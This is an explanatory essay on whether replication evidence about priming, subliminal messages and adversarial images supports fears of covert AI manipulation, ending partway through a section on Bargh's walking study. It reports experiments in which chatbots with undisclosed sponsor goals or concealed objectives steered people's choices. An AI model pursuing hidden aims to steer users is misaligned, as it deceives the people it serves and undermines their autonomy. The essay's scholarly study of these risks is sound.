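# Does the replication record on nonconscious influence support fears of covert AI manipulation?

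## What influence below awareness means and how it is tested

Psychologists call an influence nonconscious when it changes a person's judgement, choice or behaviour without that person knowing it. Researchers have argued for more than a century about how common such influence is. By the early 2000s, a popular view held that much of what people decide happens outside awareness, and several striking experiments seemed to support it. When other laboratories repeated those experiments, many of the results did not replicate. People now talk every day with AI systems that companies design and instruct, and some writers on AI ethics warn that these systems could steer users through cues the users never notice. How seriously to take this warning depends on which findings replicated and on what exactly the user would have to be unaware of. Writers on both sides tend to be vague about the second point.

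A 2026 dispute over AI agents that bargain on someone's behalf shows how unclear the meaning of influence below awareness can be. Such agents exist. In a competition that MIT Sloan described in June 2026, the winning agent went through nearly 400 negotiations. In *Ethical guidelines for designing, developing, and deploying AI negotiation agents*, Smolinski and three co-authors worry, among other things, that an agent could exploit "unconscious priming far more precisely" than a human could. Priming means exposing someone to a word or image that brings related ideas more readily to mind. As evidence, they cite the psychologist John Bargh's 1996 experiments, in which people walked more slowly after reading words about old age.

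Ulrich Schimmack, a psychologist who writes about unreliable findings in his field, replied that August in *Is Subliminal Manipulation Really the Threat?*, published by Replication Index. He pointed out that a later and larger study failed to reproduce the slow walking, and that an older meta-analysis of subliminal advertising put its effect on consumer choice at a correlation of only 0.059. He also asked why a negotiating agent would bother with subliminal influence when it can learn which arguments appeal to the other person, stress some facts over others, create urgency, flatter and build trust, none of which requires a contested theory of the unconscious.

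Schimmack is probably right about where the larger risk lies, but the exchange conflates different kinds of influence. Bargh's participants read the old-age words in plain view, so the walking experiment did not use subliminal messages, which are too brief or too faint to perceive consciously. The advertising figure does concern subliminal messages, so it is weak evidence about the effect of words in plain view. The open persuasion that Schimmack describes can also go partly unnoticed. Someone can read every word of a flattering message without realizing that the flattery worked or that the flatterer had something to sell.

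### Unaware of what?

A person can be *unaware of the stimulus*, meaning they did not consciously perceive the word, image or sound. For example, a cinema might flash a brand name for a hundredth of a second and cover it with a pattern before anyone can read it. The AI equivalent would be a voice assistant that mixes a brand name into its speech too quietly for the listener to hear.

Someone *unaware of the influence* perceived the material but does not know that it changed their judgement. A shopper hears a jingle on the radio, buys that brand an hour later and attributes the choice to price. A user asks an AI assistant whether to change jobs, reads all of a reply that dwells on mortgages and redundancies, stays in the job and attributes the decision to their own good sense. This is sometimes hard to distinguish from being unaware of the stimulus. Newell and Shanks, in *Unconscious influences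 on decision making* (2014), a critical review of the field, mention a diner who picks a dish partly because of its position on the menu. They count the position as a cue that the diner was not aware of, even though the diner was holding the menu.

A person is *unaware of the aim* when they do not know that the source is trying to move them in a particular direction, as when a friend recommends a mortgage broker without mentioning the referral fee. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) describes a similar experiment with a chatbot. People browsed a real catalogue of e-books and chose one to keep, and in one condition the chatbot had instructions to talk them towards sponsored titles. It had a covert goal, an objective that nobody disclosed to the person in the conversation. Those shoppers could read every recommendation, and some might have said that it persuaded them,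 but they did not know that a sponsor was behind it. A hidden aim may account for much of the effect by itself. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) reports an experiment with 233 participants in which an agent with a concealed objective shifted people's choices, and giving the agent a repertoire of psychological tactics as well added little.

The older psychology does not consider whether people know the aim of an influence. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), which underlies much of the later work, says that people in experiments are sometimes unaware that a stimulus existed, that they responded, or that the stimulus affected their response. It does not list the experimenter's purpose, perhaps because experimenters routinely hid it. When Doyen, Klein and colleagues (2012) repeated Bargh's walking study in *Behavioral Priming*, they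 told their students that the task was a French test. A cover story like this hides the aim from both the experimental and control groups, so comparing the groups cannot show what effect that ignorance has.

Writers on digital ethics often use one word for a hidden stimulus, a hidden influence and a hidden aim. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, treat manipulation as hidden influence, and "hidden" could refer to any of the three. Common fears differ in which one is hidden. The European Union's ban on subliminal techniques in AI is named for messages that nobody perceives, whereas paid recommendations can cause worry even if only their purpose is concealed.

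| The fear | What the target would have to miss |
|---|---|
| An app slips in words, images or sounds below the threshold of perception | The stimulus |
| A negotiating agent picks words that prime the other side | The influence |
| An assistant puts the option its owner prefers at the top of the list | The influence, and usually the aim |
| A companion chatbot flatters its users into trusting it | The influence, sometimes the aim |
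| A shopping assistant pushes what a sponsor paid for | The aim |
| A system tailors open arguments to one person | Perhaps the aim, perhaps nothing |

### What a test of awareness has to do

Showing that someone was unaware means proving a negative. The usual experiment measures behaviour, to see whether a cue had an effect, and awareness, mostly by asking participants. If their behaviour changed and their answers show no awareness of the cue, the experimenter infers an unconscious influence. Newell and Shanks argue that this inference holds only if the awareness measure is relevant, sensitive, immediate and reliable. Doyen, Klein and colleagues (2014), in *On the other side of the mirror*, describe what remains possible when a measure is inadequate.

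A relevant test of awareness asks about whatever actually drove the choice. In an experiment that Nisbett and Wilson made famous, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair furthest to the right. They explained their choice by quality. Nobody mentioned position, and people denied its influence when asked. Newell and Shanks, taking up an argument from 1978, dispute the apparent conclusion that position influenced the shoppers unconsciously. Shoppers mostly inspected the stockings from left to right. If they preferred each new pair as long as it was no worse than the last, they would always end up preferring the right-hand pair, and they would be correct to say they had chosen on quality. On this account, position mattered only because it fixed the order of inspection. To show an unconscious influence, the experimenters would have had to ask how shoppers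 compared the pairs, but they asked about position instead.

A sensitive test can detect knowledge that people hold weakly or struggle to put into words. Doctors, for example, often describe poorly how they weigh symptoms. In a study described by Newell and Shanks, Harries and colleagues had general practitioners make prescribing decisions for 130 imaginary patients, then worked out how much weight each doctor gave to blood pressure, cholesterol and other factors. Ten months later, each doctor looked at twelve bar charts of such weightings, one of them their own, and picked the three that seemed closest to their own practice. They included their own chart 48% of the time, against 25% by chance, so their insight was far from perfect but better than their descriptions in their own words had suggested.

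The timing of questions about awareness also matters. People quickly forget faint impressions, so a question at the end of a session may miss awareness that a question at the right moment would have detected. Asking on every trial avoids this delay but can lead to what Doyen and colleagues call the observer paradox, in which the question draws attention to the cue and may create the awareness it was meant to measure. This problem can be small when the cues are in plain view. Lagnado and colleagues had people predict outcomes from several clues and rate, after every prediction, how much they had relied on each clue. The ratings followed the clues that people actually used, and in a further experiment, having to give ratings left overall accuracy unchanged.

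In this context, a reliable measure responds to awareness and not to politeness, embarrassment or a guess at what the experimenter wants to hear. Caution distorts answers too. Suppose a word flashes up on 50 of 100 trials, and a careful participant says "I saw it" on 10 of those 50 and on 1 of the 50 blanks. A subjective measure, which accepts each report as true, would count the word as unseen on 40 of the 50 trials where it appeared. An objective measure, which compares answers across all the trials, would show that the participant could tell the difference, because they reported seeing the word much more often when it was there. Critics of objective measures reasonably reply that a participant could tell the difference without consciously experiencing the word.

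### Why "I noticed nothing" is weak evidence

Bargh's team ran an experiment specifically to question people about the old-age words, and reported that only 1 of 19 showed any awareness of the connection with the elderly. The claim that the effect was unconscious depends largely on that figure. Newell and Shanks object that most of the questions were about other things, such as the purpose of the study, and that the team published no comparison between the answers of people who had seen the old-age words and those who had not.

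Doyen and colleagues questioned participants more carefully. Among the students who had unscrambled sentences containing old-age words, four (just under 7%) said that the sentences had to do with old people. All participants then saw pictures of an athletic person, an Arab person, a disabled person and an elderly person, and had to choose the category that might have featured in the task. The students who had seen the old-age words picked the elderly person more often than chance, while the control group spread its choices evenly. Almost none of the students who had seen those words reported awareness in response to the open question, but their multiple-choice answers moments later showed a possible trace of it.

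It is less clear what the trace was. The students may have half-noticed the theme and not thought it worth mentioning. Or the words may have made the idea of old age more available, so that the picture felt right, in which case the picture test detected the priming itself. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations, but they do show that a blank answer to an open question does not establish that nothing reached awareness.

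People's answers about what influenced them have a further weakness. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their choices by drawing on a theory of what usually causes such choices and naming whatever seems plausible, rather than by remembering how they chose. If that is right, people are guessing whether they say something affected them or deny it. In one of their examples, people wrote essays against their own opinions, and their opinions then moved towards the essays. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion as the old one. Poor memory would explain this as well as poor introspection does, which is the reason for asking promptly.

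Chatbot experiments require the same care. The e-book study tested whether shoppers knew the chatbot's aim by measuring whether they detected bias. A shopper could detect the bias and still misjudge how much the chatbot had influenced them.

### Reading the numbers

Most of the evidence on these influences is reported as an *effect size*, usually written d. This is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals vary. Higgins, Li and Deeks (2023) list it under its medical name, the standardized mean difference, in *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect*. By the psychologist Jacob Cohen's rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

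Such numbers mean little until they become people. Imagine that everyone has some inclination to buy a certain book, that inclinations follow a bell curve, and that those above a threshold buy. An influence of size d shifts the whole curve upwards by d standard deviations. If a share p would have bought anyway, the new share is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + d), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the function that turns a position on the bell curve into a percentage. With p at 50% and d at 0.2, the new share is Φ(0.2), or 58%, a gain of 8 percentage points. The gain depends heavily on the starting point:

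| Would have bought anyway | d = 0.2 | d = 0.5 | d = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | +2 points | +8 points | +15 points |
| 20% | +6 points | +17 points | +28 points |
| 50% | +8 points | +19 points | +29 points |

A table in Cochrane's handbook for medical reviewers equates an effect size (d) of 0.2 with a difference of 6 percentage points, which is consistent with a starting share of about 20%. Schimmack's correlation of 0.059 for subliminal advertising corresponds to a d of about 0.12 for two groups of equal size, or at most 5 extra buyers in 100. That increase would be valuable to a firm with a million customers, but it would not give the firm control over any individual customer.

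Even that figure may be too high because of *publication bias*, the tendency of journals and authors to publish positive results and leave others unpublished. Small studies make the bias worse. With 20 people in each group, a difference must reach a d of about 0.64 to be statistically significant at the usual threshold. If the true effect is 0.2, every such study that reports a significant result in the expected direction overstates it at least threefold, which inflates the average of the published studies.

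Researchers have two main remedies. A *preregistered* study puts its hypotheses and analysis on public record before anyone sees the data, so nobody can search the data for a comparison that happens to work. A *close replication* follows the original procedure as closely as possible with new participants. A replication can still miss a real effect if it has too few participants. To have an 80% chance of detecting a d of 0.2, a study needs nearly 400 people per group; with 60 per group, the chance is about 20%. A modest replication that finds nothing is therefore strong evidence against a large effect but little evidence against a tiny one.

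*Heterogeneity* is variation in an effect between studies beyond what chance would produce. If the true effects of a technique average 0.2 across settings, with a standard deviation of 0.2, the technique does nothing or backfires in roughly one setting in six. The average across such studies is a poor guide to how a particular chatbot would affect a particular group of users.

### The sceptics and a critic

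Newell and Shanks, the best-known sceptics about the unconscious in decision making, concluded in a 2014 review that there is "little convincing evidence" of unconscious influences in the areas they examined, and that any such influences have narrow effects. Those areas included priming and the claim that people choose better after a few minutes of distraction than after careful thought. In one study, 60% of distracted participants picked the best car, compared with 25% of those who deliberated. Newell and Shanks reply that this is evidence of unconscious influence only if distraction also beats an immediate decision, since otherwise the deliberation may just have gone badly. They add that experiments have rarely found distraction better than both deliberation and an immediate decision.

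Newell and Shanks also question the evidence from a well-known card game in which players learn by trial and error which decks lose money. Some psychologists held that bodily signals, measured as sweat on the skin, steer players away from the bad decks before they know why. On Newell and Shanks's reading, players consciously know about the decks by about the 20th card and choose well by about the 40th, while the skin signal separates good decks from bad only around the 80th. One study put the signal at around the 30th card, but even there the players' awareness came no later than their preference for the good decks.

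Their book *Open Minded* (2023) presents the case to a general audience. In UNSW's *We're in control*, his university's article about the book, Newell proposes inverting the familiar image of the mind as an iceberg, so that most of it is above the surface. The argument is that much of the evidence for unconscious influence fails to replicate, and that conscious processes explain the rest better.

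In *Balancing the evidential scales for the mental unconscious*, a review of the book, the philosopher Aliya Dewey accepts much of this. She credits the book with showing that processes which at first seem impossible to report often become reportable under better questioning, and she agrees that this raises the standard for anyone who claims an unconscious cause. But she argues that unconscious processes are harder to demonstrate than conscious ones. A researcher can show that people can report a process by finding one set of conditions in which they do, whereas showing that they cannot would mean ruling out every set of conditions, which is impossible. Language also lets researchers direct several questions at the same conscious thought, and they have no comparably precise tool for unconscious ones. Good evidence for unconscious processes would be scarce whether or not they exist, so Dewey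 charges the book with treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence. She adds that its target is vague because it never defines what would make an unconscious process *mental*.

This is a good objection to the claim about explanation, but it does not support the effects that failed to replicate. If words about old age do not slow people down, there is no slowing for either a conscious or a nonconscious process to explain.

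Even if the sceptics are completely right, that would settle less about covert manipulation than it seems to. Newell and Shanks consider whether people can report what influenced them when asked the right question promptly and in the right form. Somebody chatting with an assistant on a phone gets no such help. The sceptics also set aside the earlier causes of a belief. They imagine a person who orders spinach because it is healthy but has forgotten that her mother once told her so. They say it would be wrong to call the influence unconscious, because she can state her reason. That seems right as psychology. But if a chatbot sponsored by a spinach company had told her instead, she could still state her reason and pass a well-designed test of awareness without knowing who gave her the reason or why.

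## Messages too brief or faint to be perceived

A person shown a subliminal message is unaware of the stimulus itself. People probably fear such messages so much because nobody can evaluate a word they never saw or ask who put it there. The evidence comes from perception researchers, who measure how an unseen word changes the speed of a keypress, and a smaller number of consumer researchers, who test whether an unseen brand name changes what people choose.

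### What a masked word does

The standard laboratory method is masked priming. A trial begins with a meaningless pattern, such as a row of hash signs, on a screen. The prime, a word or a digit, replaces it for a few hundredths of a second. A second pattern, the mask, then covers the same spot and erases the image the prime would otherwise leave. The target then appears in plain view, and the participant responds as quickly as possible by pressing one of two keys. In one common version, the participant judges whether a digit is above or below 5. People answer slightly faster when a hidden 1 precedes a visible 3, which requires the same key, than when it precedes a visible 8.

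The awareness check usually comes at the end. The experimenter reveals that each trial contained a hidden item, runs more trials, and asks the participant to classify the hidden items instead of the visible ones. Researchers score the answers with d′ ("d prime"), a different measure from the effect size d. If the hidden items are nouns and verbs, d′ is z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of nouns that the person calls nouns, F is the share of verbs that the person wrongly calls nouns, and z converts each share into a position on the bell curve. A d′ of 0 means the person is guessing, while a d′ of 1 corresponds to about 69% correct for someone with no bias towards either answer.

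Masked primes affect responses. Van den Bussche, Van den Noortgate and Reynvoet (2009), in *Mechanisms of Masked Priming*, pooled experiments from 1983 to 2006 and found significant priming overall. How deeply people process the hidden item is less certain. In many experiments the same digits appear as both primes and targets, so participants may learn to link each digit to a key without processing its meaning. In 2001, Damian used primes that never appeared as targets, and the effect disappeared. Other laboratories did find priming with new primes, and Van den Bussche and colleagues conclude that people can process the meaning of a hidden word, although the learned link to a key makes the effect larger.

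The best evidence that some of this happens without awareness comes from experiments that vary the gap between prime and mask. Schmidt, Wolkersdorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Unconscious cognition without post hoc selection artifacts*, point out that with certain masks a longer gap makes the prime harder to identify but increases its effect on the keypress. If seeing the prime caused the effect, the effect should shrink as the prime becomes harder to identify.

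Messages too brief or faint to be perceived have very small effects that fade quickly. In five experiments on French words, Berkovitch and Dehaene presented a hidden word, then had people sort a visible word by a grammatical feature, such as whether it was a noun or a verb. The hidden word either shared that feature or did not. When Hernández-Gutiérrez, Sorrel and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data in *The Conscious Side of ‘Subliminal’ Linguistic Priming*, a matching hidden word sped up responses by between 3 and 16 milliseconds. Tal and Mudrik (2024), in *No Evidence for Unconscious Initiation and Following of Arithmetic Rules*, say it is widely accepted that unconscious effects last a few hundred milliseconds at most. An advertiser would need the effect to last until the customer reached the shop.

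### From popcorn to iced tea

In 1957, the marketing expert James Vicary claimed that he had flashed "Eat Popcorn" and "Drink Coca Cola" during a film, too briefly for the audience to notice, and that popcorn sales had risen by 57.7% and Coca-Cola sales by 18.1%. According to Bermeitinger, Goelz and colleagues (2009), in *The hidden persuaders break into the tired brain*, the claim was known to be a publicity hoax by 1962 at the latest. It had already influenced legislation in several states, as Huestegge notes in *Effects of subliminal brand priming on subsequent consumer choice?*, and people still repeat it.

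Real experiments followed, with conflicting results. Schimmack's argument against the fear of subliminal AI cited a correlation of 0.059, which comes from a 1996 meta-analysis by Trappey. Most psychologists at the time concluded that subliminal advertising did not work. In 1994, Brannon and Brock had described subliminal research as a three-act play in which someone observes an effect in the field, someone else demonstrates it in a laboratory, and then nobody can reproduce it.

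Karremans, Stroebe and Claus reopened the question in 2006 with a more modest idea, that a hidden brand name can perhaps direct an existing desire but not create one. As Bermeitinger and colleagues describe the study, participants did a visual detection task during which the screen flashed either "Lipton Ice" or the meaningless "Npeic Tol" 25 times. They then made an imaginary choice between Lipton Ice and a brand of mineral water. Among those shown the real name, thirstier participants were more likely to choose Lipton Ice. The meaningless letters produced no such pattern. In a second experiment, the researchers made half of the participants thirsty with a salty sweet, and again the hidden name affected only thirsty people.

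The study by Karremans and colleagues had a weakness in its awareness check. Each flash lasted 23 milliseconds, and some people in other laboratories had identified primes that lasted only 17. The researchers also ran the check on separate participants and asked them to report the hidden word, which is harder than picking it from two options.

Bermeitinger and colleagues built a computer game in which a figure jumps for banknotes, and hid one of two invented logos for glucose tablets in it, for 10 milliseconds at a time. Between rounds, the 64 players could eat tablets from two bowls, each marked with one of the logos. Tired players ate more from the bowl whose logo had flashed, but rested players did not. Every player then took a test that asked which logo had appeared. The experiment was cleverer than the original because it measured what people ate instead of what they said they would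 drink. But it was small, and the game also flashed the German word for "concentration" to every player to strengthen the need that the tablets were supposed to meet.

A later online study, *Who does Red Bull give wings to?* (2015), found that people shown the hidden words "Red Bull" wanted the drink somewhat more than people shown scrambled letters. The correlation was 0.19, about three times Trappey's figure. The researchers could not control how long the words stayed on each person's screen, and a few participants reported reading them. The researchers excluded them, but others may have glimpsed the words without saying so.

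Huestegge's group in Würzburg then tried to repeat the thirst effect with many more people. The first experiment had 230 participants, some made thirsty and some not, and gave mixed results, with some signs that a hidden drink brand affected choices. The second made all 146 participants as thirsty as possible, because the effect should be strongest in thirsty people, and found no effect. Huestegge concludes that the data do not support subliminal brand priming. The report is a conference abstract without effect sizes, so it deserves less weight than a full paper. If the 146 people were split evenly into two groups, the second experiment had roughly an 85% chance of detecting a medium effect (d = 0.5) but only about an 11% chance of detecting one as small as Trappey's average.

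The positive studies all looked for effects in people with particular traits or states, which ought to lower confidence in them. The hidden brand worked on thirsty people in one study and tired people in another, and the Red Bull researchers looked for a special sensitivity in people who seek strong sensations. This makes sense in theory, since a thirsty person has some use for a drink, but each additional trait or state that researchers measure gives them another chance of finding a group in which the effect seems to appear. Even taken at face value, the results concern which product people pick when they already want something of that kind. They do not suggest that a hidden message could make someone want a drink, let alone change a vote.

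### Hidden numbers, instructions and grammar

Other researchers have claimed that unseen material can affect estimates and even carry instructions. The claim about estimates builds on anchoring, a well-replicated effect in which people who have just considered an arbitrary number give estimates closer to it. Two papers reported anchoring even when people did not consciously see the number. Mussweiler and Englich (2005) found it when people took their time, whereas Reitsma-van Rooijen and Daamen (2006) found it only when people hurried.

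Röseler, Schütz and colleagues (2021), in *Evidence against subliminal anchoring*, ran preregistered close replications of both. In the first, participants stared at flickering letters for a minute while the number 10,000 or 40,000 appeared among them ten times, for 33 milliseconds each, and then estimated the price of an average middle-class car. Those shown the high number estimated about €19,400 on average, and those shown the low number about €24,400. This difference was in the opposite direction to an anchoring effect, but well within chance. In the second, participants were exposed to a hidden 10 or 90 before estimating the chance that a lung disease would return to India.

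| Experiment | Original d | Replication d | People in the replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car price, no hurry | 0.69 | −0.15 | 165 |
| Disease, no hurry | −0.28 | 0.23 | 79 |
| Disease, in a hurry | 0.87 | 0.10 | 91 |

Both replications had flaws. In the first, participants picked the right number in 5.7 of 10 trials on average, so some of them could partly see it. That makes the first result harder to dismiss, because a partly visible number should influence people at least as much as an invisible one, unless they noticed it and overcorrected. In the second, 59 of the 170 participants took part online because of the pandemic. Pooling the two replications, Röseler and colleagues could rule out an effect of 0.25 but not a much smaller one.

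An experiment by Ric and Muller (2012) came closest to Vicary's story because its hidden material included an instruction. Participants received an unseen word that told them either to add two numbers or merely to represent them, then two unseen digits, such as 2 and 3. More than a second later, a visible 5 appeared, and people responded to it faster if the hidden word had been "add". To produce this result, participants would have to read an unseen command, remember it, apply it to unseen digits and keep the answer ready for far longer than masked effects normally last.

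Tal and Mudrik ran a preregistered replication with three times as many trials. In their first experiment, they adjusted the display to each person's threshold to make the hidden items as strong as possible while keeping them invisible. A second experiment stayed closer to the original. Neither experiment produced the effect. Words were hard to keep invisible in the first experiment, even in a dim laboratory with the display set for each viewer. Of 269 people tested, 74 could identify the hidden material better than chance, and only 126 remained after these and other exclusions. Restoring the people excluded for other reasons did not change the main findings.

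Repeating a statement usually makes it seem truer. *The evasive truth* (2023) tested whether flashing part of a statement beforehand, too briefly to be seen, would do the same, and found that it did not. Showing that part openly did not work either, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether the flashes failed because they were invisible.

The most relevant work for fears about hidden text is the meta-analysis by Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues. They collected 16 experiments, with 328 participants in all, in which a supposedly unseen word sped up the processing of a grammatically similar one. They pooled the awareness checks, rather than the speed effects, to find out whether the words had really been invisible. Average d′ was 0.11 (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.16), which means an unbiased participant would answer about 52% of the checks correctly, compared with 50%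 by chance.

The difference is tiny, but the original researchers had generally assumed there was none. In 9 of the 16 experiments, taken individually, the awareness check could not distinguish participants from guessers, and researchers had treated this as evidence that the words were unseen. But detecting awareness at the average level would have taken about 49 people, and the largest experiment had 39. Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues then put the speed effects and awareness scores from the Berkovitch and Dehaene experiments on a common scale. The hidden words influenced keypresses a little more than deliberate guesses (0.113 against 0.045), but the difference could easily be due to chance. Two of the five experiments showed more influence than awareness, so the analysis weakens the case for unconscious grammar processing but does not rule it out. The analysis also rests on only four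 studies, whose results varied more than chance would explain.

### When people who scored zero had seen something

When masks fail to hide the primes from everyone, many experimenters drop the participants who could see them and analyse the rest. This method is vulnerable to *regression to the mean*, which occurs because extreme scores are partly luck. *Kelley's Paradox and strength skewness in research on unconscious mental processes* (Lee, Berry and Shanks, 2024) illustrates the problem with two groups of students who take an unreliable test. The average true ability is 60 in one group and 40 in the other. Among students who score about 50, those from the stronger group have an average true ability of 55 and those from the weaker group 45.

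The same reasoning applies to awareness. *Reliability* is the share of the variation in test scores that reflects real differences between people instead of error. The best estimate of someone's true score is

reliability × observed score + (1 − reliability) × group average.

Suppose the average awareness in an experiment is a d′ of 0.5 and the awareness test has a reliability of 0.3. People who score exactly zero then have an expected true score of 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. They appear unaware, but on a much longer test they would get about 57% right, because many of them had seen something and guessed unluckily. With a reliability of 0.9, their expected true score would be only 0.05.

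If there were no unconscious priming and each unit of true awareness sped up responses by 20 milliseconds, the people who scored zero on awareness would still respond 7 milliseconds faster after a matching prime (0.35 × 20). That is about the size of effect that Berkovitch and Dehaene found, and an experimenter who had dropped the "aware" participants would report it as unconscious. *Regressive research* (Shanks, 2016) shows the same thing with 200 simulated participants whose priming and awareness both depend on one underlying quantity. Average priming was 101 for the whole group and 64 for those who scored zero or below on awareness, although the simulation contained no unconscious process.

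Researchers disagree about how much of the published evidence regression to the mean explains. Sklar, Goldstein and Hassin (2021), in *Regression to the Mean Does Not Explain Away Nonconscious Processing*, argue that Shanks overestimates the problem. Yaron, Zeevi and colleagues (2023), in *Progressing, not regressing*, examined real data and found that only 4 of the 18 awareness tests they could check reached a conventional standard of reliability. But they point out that reliability has to be low when everyone is truly unaware, since there are then no real differences between people for the test to pick up. The formula also implies that if the group's average awareness is zero, people who score zero have an expected true score of zero, however unreliable the test. An unreliable test misleads only if the group as a whole could see something. With the average of 0.11 from the grammar experiments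 and a reliability of 0.3, people who score zero would have an expected true score of about 0.08.

Yaron and colleagues therefore built a test that estimates how large a false effect misclassified participants could produce. It first identifies people who were almost certainly unaware of the primes and shuffles their data to remove any effect. It then simulates new awareness scores for everyone, so that some people who saw the primes score below the cut-off, as might happen in a real experiment. Repeating this 1,000 times gives a range of effects that regression to the mean alone could cause. Two of five published positive effects were larger than that range. None of the 14 published null results turned positive.

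Two of the five findings held up, so regression does not explain all of them, but most of this small set lost their support. The three that failed may still be real, because in simulations the new test missed a small true effect about 30% of the time even under good conditions. Schmidt and colleagues argue that researchers should stop picking out "unseen" trials, since a participant can rate a prime as invisible and still identify it fairly well. They prefer designs that do not require participants to be completely unaware, such as the one that varies the gap between prime and mask.

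This dispute matters less for fears about manipulation than for theories of consciousness. Someone whose true d′ is 0.35 would probably say they had seen nothing, and a company could exploit that whether or not a psychologist would call the person unaware. The stronger reason to doubt these fears is that the effects are small and short-lived.

### What an AI system could show or play

Ordinary chat text is not subliminal, because the user reads it. To hide a word, software would have to control the screen frame by frame and follow the word with a mask. On a display that refreshes 60 times a second, one frame lasts about 17 milliseconds. The company that makes an app could do this, and so perhaps could an AI system that writes its own web pages or animations. A language model that only sends text to somebody else's app could not. ("Subliminal learning" between AI models, in which one model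 picks up traits from another's output, is a different phenomenon with no human viewer.)

The replications suggest that people would soon notice hidden words outside the laboratory. Röseler and colleagues let some participants do the car-price experiment at home, and about a third of all participants noticed the flickering. Viewers could also notice words hidden in video. At the 24 frames per second typical of films, a single frame lasts 42 milliseconds, and some of those participants managed to read numbers shown for less time than that. Faint speech from a voice assistant is harder to judge because the experiments in this section all used screens.

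If a hidden word attracted some people and repelled others, its average effect could be zero, but a personal assistant that learned how each user reacted could still exploit it, unlike Vicary's cinema. Yaron, Faivre and colleagues (2025), in *Individual differences do not mask effects of unconscious processing*, looked for this pattern in 26 null effects from 470 people and found no reliable evidence that opposite reactions were cancelling out. They did find some hidden effects when they applied similar tests to null results from other areas of psychology, so the method can detect them.

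Images deserve more attention because an AI system can alter a picture without flashing it. Computer vision programs can be fooled by an *adversarial perturbation*, a pattern of small pixel changes that makes a program mistake, say, an elephant for a clock. Researchers create it by calculating which changes would push the program towards the wrong answer. People still see the elephant, perhaps with a little noise.

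The noise can influence people slightly too. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) reported that such patterns biased people who had very little time to look. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) began with a similar test, using brief, masked pictures and fairly strong alterations. Their 38 participants misidentified the altered pictures more often than control pictures, by about 4 to 9 percentage points. That result was open to doubt because strong alterations may simply cover up useful parts of a picture.

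They then removed the time limit. Participants saw two versions of the same photograph side by side and chose which looked more like some object. In one experiment, the photograph might show an omelette, with one version altered towards "cat" and the other towards something else, and participants chose which omelette looked more like a cat. People answered differently about the same pair when the question changed, so they were not just picking the clearer image. About 390 people took part in each of three such experiments. The smallest alteration in the omelette experiment moved no colour value by more than 2 on a scale from 0 to 255. At that level, people made the predicted choice 52% of the time, against 50% by chance. Larger alterations had larger effects. A neural network that was not used to design the images gave the predicted answer for the smallest alteration 85% of the time.

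Another study of pictures that fool machines, *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020), gives reason for caution. It found that people's agreement with neural networks dropped to near chance once the experimenters controlled for the answer choices and for superficial features such as colour. However, most of those tests used more conspicuous images, and the later experiments had their own controls, so the small bias is probably real.

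This effect also differs from the others in this section. The viewer can look at the picture for as long as they like and may notice that it is grainy, but does not know that the grain favours one answer. When the alterations are smallest, the viewer may not perceive them at all. The effect requires no mask or careful timing, and software can produce the altered images automatically. For this reason, Veerabadran and colleagues warn that even a weak effect could matter across a large population.

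Moving a choice from 50% to 52% takes a d of only 0.05 by the bell-curve calculation used earlier for book buyers, less than half of Trappey's already small average for subliminal advertising. The omelette question also removed everything that normally guides a choice, since both photographs showed the same thing and neither looked much like a cat. Veerabadran and colleagues designed it that way because the visible content of a picture ordinarily outweighs the hidden signal. When participants simply had to name what a single altered picture showed, they made few mistakes. Nobody in these experiments bought anything, and a shopper comparing two sofas has price, colour and shape to go on. The researchers ask whether such alterations could make a politician's face look more trustworthy, but they did not test this.

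## Incidental words and cues that are seen but not suspected

In most of the experiments that made unconscious influence famous, participants could see the stimulus but didn't suspect that it might influence them. They read some words or wrote a paragraph, then did a seemingly unrelated task, and the earlier material supposedly changed how they did it. Psychologists call this *social priming*. Chatbots seem well suited to it because they communicate in words that people read anyway, but social priming experiments have replicated very poorly.

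### What social priming adds to semantic priming

The first step in social priming comes from *semantic priming*, one of the most dependable effects in psychology. People recognise "nurse" faster after reading "doctor" than after reading an unrelated word. The usual explanation is that activation spreads in memory from a word to related words, so the reader needs less input from the page to recognise them. Pashler, Coburn and Harris (2012), in *Priming of Social Distance*, point out that hundreds of laboratories have repeated such effects, and that the effect is useful because related things tend to occur together.

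In *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies*, Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues (2024) contrast social priming with semantic priming. The theory of social priming adds several steps. In this theory, a word such as "wrinkle" activates the idea of old people, which activates a stereotypical trait such as slowness, and the thought of slowness makes the person move slowly. In some versions, the word activates a goal instead of a trait, so reading "succeed" activates the goal of doing well and the person tries harder. Only the first step is semantic priming, so evidence about the words "nurse" and "doctor" does not support the later steps.

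Each extra step should weaken the effect. Suppose that reading the words raises the activation of "old age" by one standard deviation, that this activation correlates at 0.5 with the activation of "slow", and that the activation of "slow" correlates at 0.3 with walking speed. If the words work only through this chain, the expected effect on walking speed is 1 × 0.5 × 0.3, or a d of 0.15. These numbers are invented, but the effect would shrink at each step with any realistic ones.

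Published social priming effects were much larger than the semantic priming effect that Pashler and colleagues calculated from one large experiment. In that experiment, 80 people each responded 80 times in each condition. The effect was statistically beyond doubt, but d was only 0.06, because people's general speeds differ by far more than a single word can change them. The social priming effects that Pashler and colleagues collected from well-known papers ranged from 0.44 to 1.06. They did not treat this as proof of error, since one experiment may not be typical of semantic priming, but it is strange for a long chain of steps to produce a much larger effect than its first step.

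### The walking experiment

In Bargh's 1996 experiment, students unscrambled sentences containing words associated with old age, such as "wrinkle" and "bingo". The researchers then secretly timed them walking down a corridor. Schimmack's *Elderly Priming* (Replication Index, August 2026) reviews the history. Bargh's team ran the experiment twice, with 30 students each time, and reported effects of d = 1.04 and d = 0.79. A d of 1 would mean that the average student who read the old-age words walked more slowly than about 84% of the students who did not.

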